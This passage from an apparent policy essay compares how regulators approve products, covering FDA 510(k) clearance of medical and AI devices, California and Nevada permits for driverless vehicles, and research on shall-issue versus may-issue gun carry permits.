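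The hip failures had causes besides the predicates. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, attributed them to a "failure to fully appreciate the differences" between one version and the next. This criticizes how reviewers made the comparison, which better reviewers or better tests could fix. For example, the ASR cup was shallower than many others, which made its edge more likely to wear, and a reviewer with the right test could have found that without any change in the legal standard. Following patients for longer would also have helped, but implants that fail over several years can pass almost any trial that a company is willing to wait for.

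After the recall, the FDA had to find out how bad the problem was across the industry. Surgeons had been implanting metal-on-metal hips for years when, in May 2011, the agency ordered the manufacturers to run surveillance studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

### Do cleared devices cause more harm?

One faulty hip implant isn't enough to judge how well the system works overall. Researchers have mostly judged it by recalls, especially Class I recalls, which the FDA reserves for devices likely to cause serious injury or death.

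Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, checked how the devices in all 113 recalls that the FDA considered high-risk from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval, the review that Congress designed for dangerous devices. Another eight were exempt from review. Heart and circulation devices made up the largest group, with 35 recalls, and 23 of those devices had 510(k) clearance.

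The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, went further in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report that the FDA had requested. Its committee concluded that 510(k) generally can't assess safety and effectiveness, because Congress designed it to assess equivalence. It recommended replacing the process with one that combined review before sale and monitoring afterward. It said there wasn't enough information to judge whether the devices already on the market were unsafe. The FDA rejected the idea of scrapping 510(k).

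The recall counts from Zuckerman and colleagues, 80 for 510(k) devices and 21 for devices with premarket approval over five years, should be weighed against the number of devices that go through each route. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and gives first-time premarket approval to a few dozen, so 510(k) appears to lead to far fewer recalls per device. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this case to the Institute's committee. He found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a Class I recall over the same years, and that more than half of the recalls involved problems that arose after the device went on sale, such as manufacturing faults, which a premarket comparison of designs would not catch.

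Recall rates per device don't show how well 510(k) works either, because cleared devices are more often low-risk products like thermometers, while approved devices are more often high-risk ones like heart valves. We would expect few thermometer recalls under any approval system, or with none. To learn what 510(k) itself contributes, a study has to compare cleared devices with one another.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined all 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. The study identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 devices (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 (48.1%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. According to ScienceBlog, new devices that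 relied on recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as those that relied on matched predicates without one.

A company can lawfully use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court removed the device from the market. Companies carry out most recalls themselves, and many recalls end with a repair or a new label while the product stays on sale. Joseph Ross of Yale, one of the researchers, told ScienceBlog that closing this loophole would need an act of Congress.

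A second study in the same issue of *JAMA* also covered less serious recalls. Devices whose applicants cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. But devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, which counts against the idea that old, unexamined predicates are the problem. Perhaps a design that has been on the market for 20 years has had more time to show its faults than one from last year.

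This evidence doesn't prove that the recalled predicate caused the later recall. Infusion pumps are complicated and often recalled, and a new infusion pump will naturally have an earlier one as its predicate. A company that makes poor products may also use its own as predicates. Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it. Even if a recalled predicate is only a warning sign, a sixfold difference in risk is a very good reason for a regulator to examine an application more closely.

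Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm because their number depends partly on how hard people look for problems. A careful company may recall a device after one near miss, while a careless one may never notice that patients are being hurt. Premarket review may also have limits whichever standard it uses. According to RAPS, Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval from 2014 to 2023 and found that most features of the devices, their main trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls. The study could include only devices that had passed review, so it doesn't show that trials are useless. But it suggests that moving every device from 510(k) to premarket approval would prevent fewer recalls than the raw counts imply.

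### An AI that diagnoses alone, and its successors

The hip implant was approved through a chain of similar earlier products, but there was no solid evidence for the product at the start of that chain. A series of AI systems for diabetic eye disease is a better example of approval by similarity, because the developer of the first system had to show that it worked.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight, but many people with diabetes don't get a yearly eye examination. IDx-DR, from the American company IDx, lets a family doctor's office do part of this examination. A staff member photographs the back of each eye and uploads the pictures. The software interprets them without needing a clinician, and reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the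 patient should return in a year.

That made it hard to compare with any earlier product. Programs that helped radiologists to spot tumours already existed, but a doctor made the final decision. A system that works alone raises the further question of what happens when it is wrong and nobody is checking. IDx therefore took the De Novo route, with a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, compared the software's answers for 819 of those patients with the judgement of a specialist reading centre. The software correctly identified 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it. IDx and the FDA had agreed beforehand on targets of 85% and 82.5%.

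The FDA granted the application in April 2018 and placed the software in a new Class II category, retinal diagnostic software. It also set special controls for later products in the category, which require makers to supply clinical data on accuracy under realistic conditions, test whether staff can use the system properly, and provide training in taking good pictures.

The FDA cleared later systems by comparing them with an earlier product. EyeArt, from Eyenuk, received 510(k) clearance in 2020 and could also flag disease severe enough to threaten a patient's sight. AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, followed in 2022, and in 2024 the FDA cleared it for use with a handheld camera. IDx has since become Digital Diagnostics, and IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore.

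Formally, this is the same kind of chain as the hip's, with each device differing in some way from the one before. But the special controls mean that a new device can't rely on similarity alone. Eyenuk had to run its own trial, in which EyeArt detected more than mild disease in 95.5% of the eyes that had it and correctly cleared 85.0% of those that didn't. The trials had different patients and slightly different methods, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems, but they do show that the second wasn't a slightly worse copy of the first.

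The protection is incomplete because the special controls require makers to measure accuracy but set no minimum. A reviewer still has to decide how much less accurate a new system may be than its predicate. If each new system were allowed to miss two more of every hundred patients with the disease than its predicate did, the detection rate would fall from 87% to 77% in five generations. A fixed minimum would prevent this and would be easy to add. It would also turn part of the review into a checklist, which seems a good trade here because the disease is well understood and specialists can grade the images.

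Regulators could use this method for other autonomous systems. The first system of a kind would get a full review, and the regulator would use what it learned to write the tests for the rest. The method depends on later systems being of the same kind as the first. Software that detects diabetic eye disease meets this condition because neither the disease nor the software's task has changed since 2018.

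### Most medical AI has thinner evidence

The eye systems are unusual among the devices on the FDA's list. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices, by Mesko's count, and most radiology software helps a specialist who also looks at the image. The specialist's review is one reason to accept less evidence for the software, but it also makes accuracy harder to judge, because the result depends on how well the specialist and the software work together.

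*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* (2025), examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

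Testing on patients before sale might catch a measurement fault that appears within a year. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the review than a recall for a cracked case would be. They still have weaknesses, since a public summary may omit a test that the company ran. Publicly traded companies also accounted for more than 90% of the recalls but only about half of the devices, perhaps because their products are in more hospitals and more people are looking for faults.

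Even accurate software may not benefit patients. It might find more small tumours and lead only to more biopsies. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that, of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices, researchers found only three that had been evaluated for their effect on patients' health. A 510(k) doesn't normally require such a study, and if the predicate never had one, the new device can be judged equivalent without one.

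### The attempt to skip the comparison

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some of this software from 510(k). The petition covered four types of device, including programs that detect or diagnose suspicious findings on a scan and triage programs that move urgent cases up a radiologist's list. Under the proposal, a maker that already held a clearance for one type could have released further products of that type without another review if it met certain conditions, including monitoring after sale.

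The case for this was mostly about false refusals. The United States expects a shortage of radiologists, and its hospitals use AI for only a tiny share of their work. If a company has already shown the FDA that it can build and test such software, reviewing its next product may add months of delay and little safety. This argument has some merit, since many permit systems review applicants with good records more lightly.

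The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that a clearance is a finding about one device and "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes that produced it, let alone those needed for the next device. The agency had evidence for this in its own files. Over several years, reviewers had put on hold every application they eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. In each case, the problems included how the company had tested performance or the results it got. Many of these companies had been through the process before.

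This is some of the best available evidence that the review has an effect. All of those products were later cleared, so a count of refusals would have missed it. The evidence doesn't show how many of the products would have hurt anyone, since a hold may end with a better explanation of a test and no change to the software. But if a company had been free to skip the review, nobody would have pointed out the problem to it.

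The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if the software went wrong, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed. When software flags a suspicious area on a mammogram, a radiologist often can't tell whether it was right without sending the patient for a biopsy, and an error in an individual case may become apparent only after a misdiagnosis. Monitoring after sale would also have been weaker than it sounded, because makers would have assessed the risk and designed their own monitoring plans, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each plan. Granting the petition would have replaced comparison with an earlier product with something much closer to the Texas signature.

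Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that it would cover more than small updates and could let entirely new products, built on new architectures or data sources, into hospitals without review. The FDA pointed makers to a narrower option, in which it agrees in advance to certain software changes. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* listed variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons for the denial.

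The FDA is still open to some exemptions. In July 2026, it named Dexcom as the first participant in TEMPO, a pilot that exempts selected digital health devices from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect data on patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Dexcom's program uses glucose readings and AI to help people manage their diet and to help screen for diabetes. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas of care (FDA, 2026). It requires participants to report results and continues to evaluate their devices. Harrison.ai's proposal would have let any qualifying company exempt itself, so the FDA's refusal of it is more consistent with the pilot than it may appear.

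Devices that use generative AI will be harder to compare with earlier products. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized none, according to Mesko. In August, the agency published a discussion paper, announced in FDA (2026), to ask how it should assess such devices before and after sale. The paper proposes sorting them by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported that approach in principle but warned that a badly calibrated classification system could delay patients' access to useful tools.

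A 510(k) review starts from the device's intended use, which reviewers generally take from the proposed label. This works for a program that answers one question about one kind of photograph. But a chatbot labeled for diabetes can also answer questions about chest pain, even if its maker never tested it on them. The first such chatbot to get a De Novo grant could become the predicate for many others, so when the FDA makes that grant, it will need to decide which answers outside the label the special controls should cover.

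## Case-by-case review: driverless vehicles in California and Nevada

When a company asks to run driverless taxis or trucks in California, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's system is safe enough and can refuse permission. Unlike a 510(k) reviewer, who can compare a new device with an old one, the DMV has no predicate. It has reviewed driverless vehicles this way since 2018. On 28 April 2026, it adopted rules that require much more evidence and allow driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds on the state's roads for the first time.

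Nevada also reviews each company, but its commissioners have relied mostly on conditions, such as limits on where the cars can go and how many a company can run.

### Three permits in sequence

In California, a company first gets a permit to test with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over immediately. It then applies to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally to deploy, which means offering a commercial service. Each application must include a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

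Light vehicles must drive at least 50,000 miles autonomously in each of two testing phases before driverless deployment, and heavy vehicles must drive 500,000 in each, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Trucks can drive up to 80% of their miles in other states if the company files the same reports that California requires. The old rules had no mileage requirement for moving from one permit to the next.

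The test miles must cover the whole "operational design domain", the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is meant to drive. A company that wants to serve San Francisco in fog can't do all its testing in sunny suburbs. During testing, companies may carry members of the public but can't charge them.

Few companies have reached the last permit stage. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six had received one for driverless testing, and three had received one for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Most companies may not have a car that can drive itself yet, so these numbers don't show that the DMV is strict.

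A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes, such as adding a new area, type of road or vehicle model, or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. It needs another 25,000 test miles (250,000 for trucks) and an updated safety case. New software is not on the list, so the company can install an update that makes none of these changes across its fleet without a new approval, much as it could in Texas, although the DMV would see later crash reports.

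### Fixed thresholds and judgement

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* mixes requirements that a clerk could check with others that need an engineer's opinion.

| For driverless deployment | Fixed part | Part that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test mileage | 50,000 or 500,000 driverless miles | Whether the miles cover the intended conditions |
| Test record | A year of reports on crashes, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic | How bad a record is too bad |
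| Safety case | Fourteen topics, with a reason for any that don't apply | Whether the argument is convincing |
| Emergency support | The company certifies that staff answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | Little |
| Traffic law | The company certifies that the system is designed to obey it | Little, unless the DMV asks for more |
| Insurance | Proof of cover, a bond or self-insurance | Little |
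| Overall risk | None | Whether the risk is "unreasonable" |

California still uses self-certification, but the company must sign its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can ask for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety.

The mileage threshold is easy to check and can keep out a poor prototype, but it can't show that a car drives as well as a person. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. A typical American drives roughly 13,000 miles a year, so a person at that limit would crash about every 15 months. Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 80 million miles on American roads, and no company could measure a rate that low in testing. The rules also set no maximum number of crashes during the required miles, so a reviewer has to interpret the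 record.

At the final stage, the DMV "shall approve" an application, the same wording as in the Texas law. But the company must first have submitted everything required and done enough testing to satisfy the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of causing a crash, killing or injuring someone, or making an injury worse. A company can't legally compel approval just by completing the form, so this is discretionary review under the functional test from the Westwood case.

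Covington, a law firm that advises vehicle companies, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The test under the previous rules was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is more realistic, because no car is free of risk, but it doesn't specify what the reviewer should compare the car with. A system could be safer than the average driver, when that average includes drunk and distracted driving, and still be less safe than a careful driver or a rival's robotaxi. If the DMV refuses an application, the company can request a hearing, but only before the department's director or a staff member the director appoints.

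### What a safety case can reveal

Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian at night. In its safety case, it might argue that the sensors detect a person at 80 metres, the software recognizes the person in time, and the car can stop within 40 metres. A reviewer can question each step. If everyone in the sensor tests wore light clothing, for example, the first step is weak and the whole claim is in doubt.

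Case-by-case review can catch hazards that nobody thought to put on a list. No item on the Texas checklist clearly covered the Waymo car that drove into floodwater. In California, the applicant must identify the conditions its vehicles can't handle, including any related to weather or wet roads, and describe what the vehicle does when it encounters them. If the application for a city that floods doesn't mention standing water, a reviewer can ask why and refuse the permit if the answer is inadequate.

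The fourteen topics in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also cover the organization behind the car, which a driving test would not. A company must describe how it maintains its fleet, investigates incidents and trains the remote staff who help when a vehicle can't handle a situation on its own. It must also give the average and maximum communication delay between those staff and the car, and explain how it tested that the operation still works with such delays.

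### How a safety case can fail

The company writes the safety case and chooses the evidence. Commenters persuaded the DMV to ask for a description of how the evidence supports the argument rather than all the evidence, which California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says "may be highly technical and voluminous." The system design section need only cover non-proprietary aspects. Reviewers can ask for more, but they have to suspect a gap first. The crash and braking reports help them spot one, because companies must submit these in a set format whether or not they support the argument.

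Reviewers will usually know less about a system than the engineers who built it. The DMV can consult outside experts, which should help. But people who understand driving software well enough to criticize it are likely to have worked for one of the applicants, or to want a job with one. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that the DMV had not publicly defined how it would choose these experts. Other commenters worried about trade secrets, and the DMV replied that its contracts would require confidentiality.

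The hardest problem for case-by-case review is a situation that neither the regulator nor the company has imagined. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo already had a deployment permit and had driven tens of millions of miles in the state. Part of the problem seems to have been that many cars needed help at once, which tests of a single car would not reveal.

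Some faults are also too obscure for a written safety case to reveal. In October 2021, a test vehicle from Pony.ai, another robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a sign. NHTSA found that the software had apparently treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut down, and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A safety case would probably have described how Pony.ai tested for software errors in general, and a reviewer might well have accepted it.

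Both incidents show why approval can't be the only safeguard, though they happened before California required safety cases and so aren't evidence that the new review fails. The DMV can now restrict part of a service when problems appear, and it used this power in November 2026 to keep Waymo off freeways.

### A second agency for paying passengers

To carry paying passengers, a robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. The Commission requires the company to get the DMV's deployment permit first. It leaves the review of the driving to the DMV and reviews how the company will serve and protect passengers. The company must submit a plan that explains, for example, how riders will find the right car, get out safely and contact the company during a trip.

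This division makes sense in principle, because judging driving software and judging a taxi service take different skills. It works less well for harm to people outside the car that doesn't involve a crash. A car may drive safely and protect its passenger but still block a fire engine when it stops. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the Commission to reject Waymo's request for commercial service throughout the city, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic, some for hours.

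The two agencies also treated Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, differently. In August 2023, the Commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service to all hours. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet, then suspended its permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

A second review can catch something the first one missed, but it also makes companies wait longer. Cities cannot vote in either review. Companies must tell local authorities which roads they will use and when, and a 2024 state law lets emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area, which addresses part of San Francisco's complaint. The DMV's new rules do not change the Commission's requirements. The Commission is reconsidering its own rules, and *Email Ruling Granting Request to Late File Reply Comments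 by Tesla, Incorporated* (Mason, 2026) gave Tesla extra time to comment on them.

### Nevada's conditions

The Nevada Transportation Authority mainly regulates limousines, movers and tow trucks. On 20 August 2026, its commissioners unanimously approved paid driverless service by Tesla, Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists the conditions. Tesla can run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. The companies need the Authority's approval to change their operating area and permission from the county's aviation department to serve the main airport. They get their permits only after staff verify that they meet the Authority's conditions.

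The condition let the commissioners approve service in the rest of the county and leave the airport to the people who run it. If they could only have approved or refused the permit, they would have had to settle the airport question themselves or delay the whole service. A condition can also limit a permit to roads where there is good evidence that the system works well, so the regulator doesn't have to refuse it because its performance elsewhere is unknown.

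Fleet caps limit how much damage a missed fault can do. Suppose that a fault causes one serious crash every 2 million miles, each car drives 200 miles a day, and the regulator needs 30 days after the first crash to investigate and stop the service. (These figures are invented.)

| Fleet | Average wait for the first crash | Further crashes expected in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 1,000 days | 0.03 |
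| 100 cars | 100 days | 0.3 |
| 5,000 cars | 2 days | 15 |

A cap of 5,000 vehicles would do little to contain this fault. With a cap of 10, the fault would probably go undetected, and a regulator who lifted the cap after a year without a crash would have learned almost nothing about it. A fleet of 100 would probably reveal the fault within the year, with much less harm than a fleet of 5,000. Caps therefore work best when they are raised in steps, with enough driving at each step to learn something before the next.

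Nevada took roughly this approach with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Gioino (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* that Zoox began in 2025 with a cap of 65 vehicles and could offer only free rides. In July 2026, the Authority raised the cap to 100 and allowed fares.

Tesla's fleet limit rose much more sharply. On 27 July, the Authority gave it an interim permit for ten cars on an approved stretch of the Las Vegas Strip, with human supervision, a 45 mph limit and no airport pickups. The approval for 5,000 came 24 days later. The day before the hearing, Gioino reported that there was still no word on when rides would start, so the commissioners can't have learned much from how the ten cars served the public.

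The August caps also match what the companies requested, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Tesla's cap is more than three times the size of its entire registered fleet in Texas in mid-November, so it may never limit the company in its first year. The commissioners may have had good reasons to accept the numbers, but a cap chosen by the applicant reflects how many vehicles it plans to run more than how many it can run safely.

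### Cost, delay and uneven treatment

California charges $3,275 for a deployment application, which is trivial for these companies. Testing costs far more, but twenty cars that each drive 100 autonomous miles a day would finish both phases of testing in 50 days. The paperwork may be the bigger burden. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) said the reporting requirements were extensive and companies needed more time to build systems for them. Commenters also objected that California's definition of a safety case goes further than the industry's.

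The DMV made several concessions. It dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route, and it replaced reports on each time the autonomous mode switched off with reports on system failures. It said the old reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. It kept the requirement for a broad safety case. It explained that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies could choose their methods but would have to explain their choice.

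An agency can use its discretion over the rules to help companies, even though its discretion over permits can hurt them. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules required a light or other signal that emergency crews could read from outside the car. After industry objections, the DMV removed this requirement and kept only an indicator inside the cabin. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, said that the deletion increased the danger to emergency crews and that no law required the DMV to make it.

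Nevada acted quickly. Electrek reported that Tesla applied in early June, so it waited about eight weeks for the interim permit and eleven for the full one. California's rules give staff 30 business days to check whether an application is complete and another 30 to point out deficiencies. Driverless applications also need 30 days of public notice. But the rules set no deadline for a final decision, and an application with unresolved deficiencies expires after a year. A slow review therefore hurts the applicant, as it does at the FDA.

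Uneven treatment is harder to judge. Zoox had carried passengers in Las Vegas for about a year and had a cap of 100 cars, while Tesla was allowed 5,000 before it had a comparable record there. Zoox may have asked for fewer cars, in which case the Authority treated both companies alike by granting their requests. If it didn't, the difference needs an explanation, and the department's announcement of the August approvals gives no reason for any of the numbers. The department's director, Kristopher Sanchez, said the framework was meant to provide "a clear process for innovation while maintaining regulatory oversight", and supported adjusting it as companies grow.

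A Clark County spokesperson complained to Gioino that the robotaxis directly affect the county's fire department, business licensing and airport, although the county doesn't authorize them. The August conditions gave the county control over airport service and required a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders, but left fleet size to the state.

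## Fixed criteria against official judgement: the evidence from gun permits

Driverless vehicles are too new to show whether the Texas checklist or California's review is better at stopping dangerous systems. But American states have issued permits to carry a gun for decades, some by fixed criteria and others by official judgement. Many have switched from one approach to the other, and researchers have compared what happened to crime afterwards.

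### Two kinds of carry permit

A carry permit lets a civilian carry a handgun in public, usually concealed. Shall-issue states grant one ministerially to anyone who meets basic requirements, such as a minimum age, a training course and a clean background check. In may-issue states, an official can refuse people who meet the requirements. PolitiFact gives the example of a police chief who turns down someone with a history of drunkenness or domestic violence but no felony conviction.

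Samaha (2023), in *Is Bruen Constitutional?*, dates may-issue laws to the early 1900s and the first shall-issue laws to the 1960s. When Florida adopted shall-issue in 1987, 26 states had may-issue laws and another 16 generally banned concealed carry. In 2022, the US Supreme Court counted 43 shall-issue states, though many of those no longer required a permit.

### Bruen and the law in 2026

New York was one of the exceptions. An applicant who wanted to carry a gun for self-defence had to show "proper cause", which the courts read as a special need for protection, distinct from the general public's. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement by six votes to three in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Second Amendment at the Supreme Court* (2022) explains. The ruling also cast serious doubt on similar laws in California, Hawaii,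 Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Washington, D.C.

The Court left shall-issue permits in place. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that states may still require fingerprints, a background check, a search of mental health records and firearms training, but may not give officials "open-ended discretion" or require applicants to show a special need. The majority left room to challenge a shall-issue system if long waits or very high fees kept ordinary citizens from getting a permit.

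In *Bruen*, the Court asked whether New York's rule fitted the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. It expressly refused to weigh costs against benefits, so the ruling is not a finding that fixed criteria are safer. Samaha argues that even the history doesn't explain the result, since both kinds of permit burden ordinary people and the may-issue kind is older. The case also depended on a constitutional right. Wrongly refusing a gun permit is therefore much more serious than wrongly refusing a robotaxi company, since nobody has a constitutional right to run a robotaxi service.

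The Court did have some reason to worry about how officials used their discretion. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), Hawaii appears to have issued just four carry licences from 2000 to 2018, so its nominally case-by-case review was a ban in practice.

The law still leaves officials some judgement. After *Bruen*, New York kept its requirement of "good moral character" and added character references, an interview with an officer and 18 hours of training. A federal appeals court upheld the character test in 2024, reasoning that the state uses character as a proxy for dangerousness. The challengers argued that the test still gave officials too much discretion, Stohr reported in *New York Gun Restrictions Left in Place by US Supreme Court*. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in April 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Antonyuk v. James* (2025). In September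 2025, the same appeals court found the requirements likely constitutional in a second case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *NY Gun Permit Requirements Can Be Enforced, Says Second Circuit* (2025).

Hawaii also tests applicants' character and temperament. In *Wolford*, the Supreme Court struck down Hawaii's ban on permit holders taking guns into shops and other private property open to the public without the owner's express consent, but it didn't rule on the character test. Under the functional test from the Westwood case, a permit that depends on an officer's opinion of somebody's character looks discretionary, whatever the state calls it.

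Most states have moved in the opposite direction. Parker, in *Guns in Public*, counts 29 states that have passed permitless carry laws since 2013. These laws let any legal gun owner carry a concealed handgun without an application or a check. North Carolina may join them. Its governor vetoed a permitless carry bill, and in mid-November 2026 the state House postponed an override vote because Republicans were two votes short (Henderson, 2026, *NC House Delays Veto Override Votes on Election and Gun Bills*).

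### Did crime rise when officials lost their discretion?

Researchers can't run an experiment on gun permit laws, so they compare states that changed their laws with states that didn't. The best-known recent comparison is *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2019), where "right-to-carry" covers shall-issue laws and looser ones.

Their main method, synthetic control, builds an artificial twin for each state that changed its law, using a weighted mix of other states. The researchers choose the weights so that the twin's crime rate closely tracks the real state's in the years before the change, then compare the two rates afterwards. In an invented example, the real state has 460 violent crimes per 100,000 people ten years after the change and its twin has 400, so the estimated effect is a 15% increase. The method relies on the twin being a good guide to what would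 have happened without the law, which nobody can check directly.

Using synthetic controls and data through 2014, Donohue and colleagues estimated that violent crime was 13–15% higher ten years after a state adopted a right-to-carry law. They calculated that the average state would have to roughly double its prison population to offset that increase. A more conventional regression gave an increase of about 9%. But the study covered 33 states and found no robust effect on homicide or property crime, according to *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of research that uses the method.

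Two critics re-ran the analysis and called the results fragile. The regression effect disappeared when they stopped weighting states by population, and their synthetic controls showed violent crime falling more often than rising. The original researchers replied that population weights are standard practice, that coding errors had spoiled the critics' estimates, and that the critics' synthetic-control results, added together, still implied a 16% increase.

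Both parts of that last point can be true. If violence falls slightly in six small states and rises sharply in two large ones, it has fallen in most states but risen where most people live. Weighting by population is better for estimating the effect on the average person, but it can let a few large states dominate the result, and other factors may have affected violence in those states. Many of these laws spread during and after the crack epidemic, which hit some places much harder than others.

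Other evidence on homicide is mixed. The same review of synthetic-control research describes a separate analysis in which only one of eight states, New Mexico, showed an increase after adopting a right-to-carry law. But in the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND, a research institute that screens gun studies for the quality of their methods, gave its highest rating, "supportive evidence", to the finding that shall-issue laws increase both total and firearm homicides. The rating reflects how consistently the sound studies find an effect in the same direction, not how large the effect is.

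For permit design, the most useful question is whether better criteria reduce harm. Doucette and colleagues studied this in a 2023 article in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, also using synthetic controls. On average, gun assaults were 9.5% higher in the first ten years after a state adopted a shall-issue law. The harm was clearest where the law lacked safeguards, and gun assaults rose more where people convicted of violent misdemeanours (crimes less serious than a felony) could get a permit. Training seems to matter too. *Using virtual reality to understand gun owner decision-making* cites an analysis of four states where permitless carry ended a live-fire training requirement, a change associated with a 32% increase in gun assaults.

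Four states is a small sample, and dividing shall-issue states by what their checklists require leaves few in each group. Doucette and colleagues also found an 8.8% increase in homicides committed *without* guns, which is hard to explain as a direct result of letting people carry guns. Police may have had less time for other crimes, or these states might have become more violent anyway. The evidence still suggests that gun violence increased after officials lost the power to refuse permits, and there is some reason to think a stricter checklist limits the increase.

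### More permits, or worse ones?

A shall-issue law changes both who gets a permit and how many people do. Crime figures combine these two effects, so the studies don't measure how well officials screened applicants. The table uses invented figures to separate the effects.

| | May-issue | Shall-issue, screening just as good | Shall-issue, screening worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit holders | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
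| Assaults a year per 10,000 holders | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total assaults a year | 2 | 10 | 15 |

The last column shows 13 more assaults than under may-issue. Eight happen because more people carry guns, and five because the officials let riskier people through. A study of state crime rates could measure the total increase but couldn't separate the two causes.

Parker's own study, published in July 2026, suggests that the number of people carrying matters a great deal. She used monthly data from thousands of police agencies to follow eleven states that dropped the permit requirement between 2015 and 2019. Violent crime rose by about 7% in the first year and gun assaults by about 12%, while assaults with other weapons didn't change significantly. The rise in gun assaults began after the states passed the laws but before they took effect. Parker concludes that, at least in the short run, people who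 already owned guns began carrying them more often. In national surveys, the number of gun owners who said they carried concealed weapons rose from about 9 million in 2015 to 16 million in 2019.

Some of the effect doesn't involve permit holders' behaviour. Thefts of guns from vehicles have risen after states relaxed their carry laws, and a stolen gun can hurt someone however carefully the state checked its owner. Police also find it harder to tell who is carrying illegally when nobody needs a permit. Arrests for weapons offences fell by more than 20% in Parker's study, although some of that must be because carrying without a permit was no longer an offence.

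Even the comparison between longer and shorter checklists has this problem. Requiring a day at a shooting range may make people safer with a gun, or it may just deter those who can't spare the day.

The same confusion could easily arise with AI. If a state replaced case-by-case review with a checklist and robotaxi crashes then tripled, unsafe software might be passing the checklist, or there might be three times as many robotaxis. Crashes per mile would help distinguish the two explanations, which is a good reason to make companies report miles as well as crashes. No state collects the equivalent figure for guns, the hours people spend carrying them.

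### What police chiefs refuse

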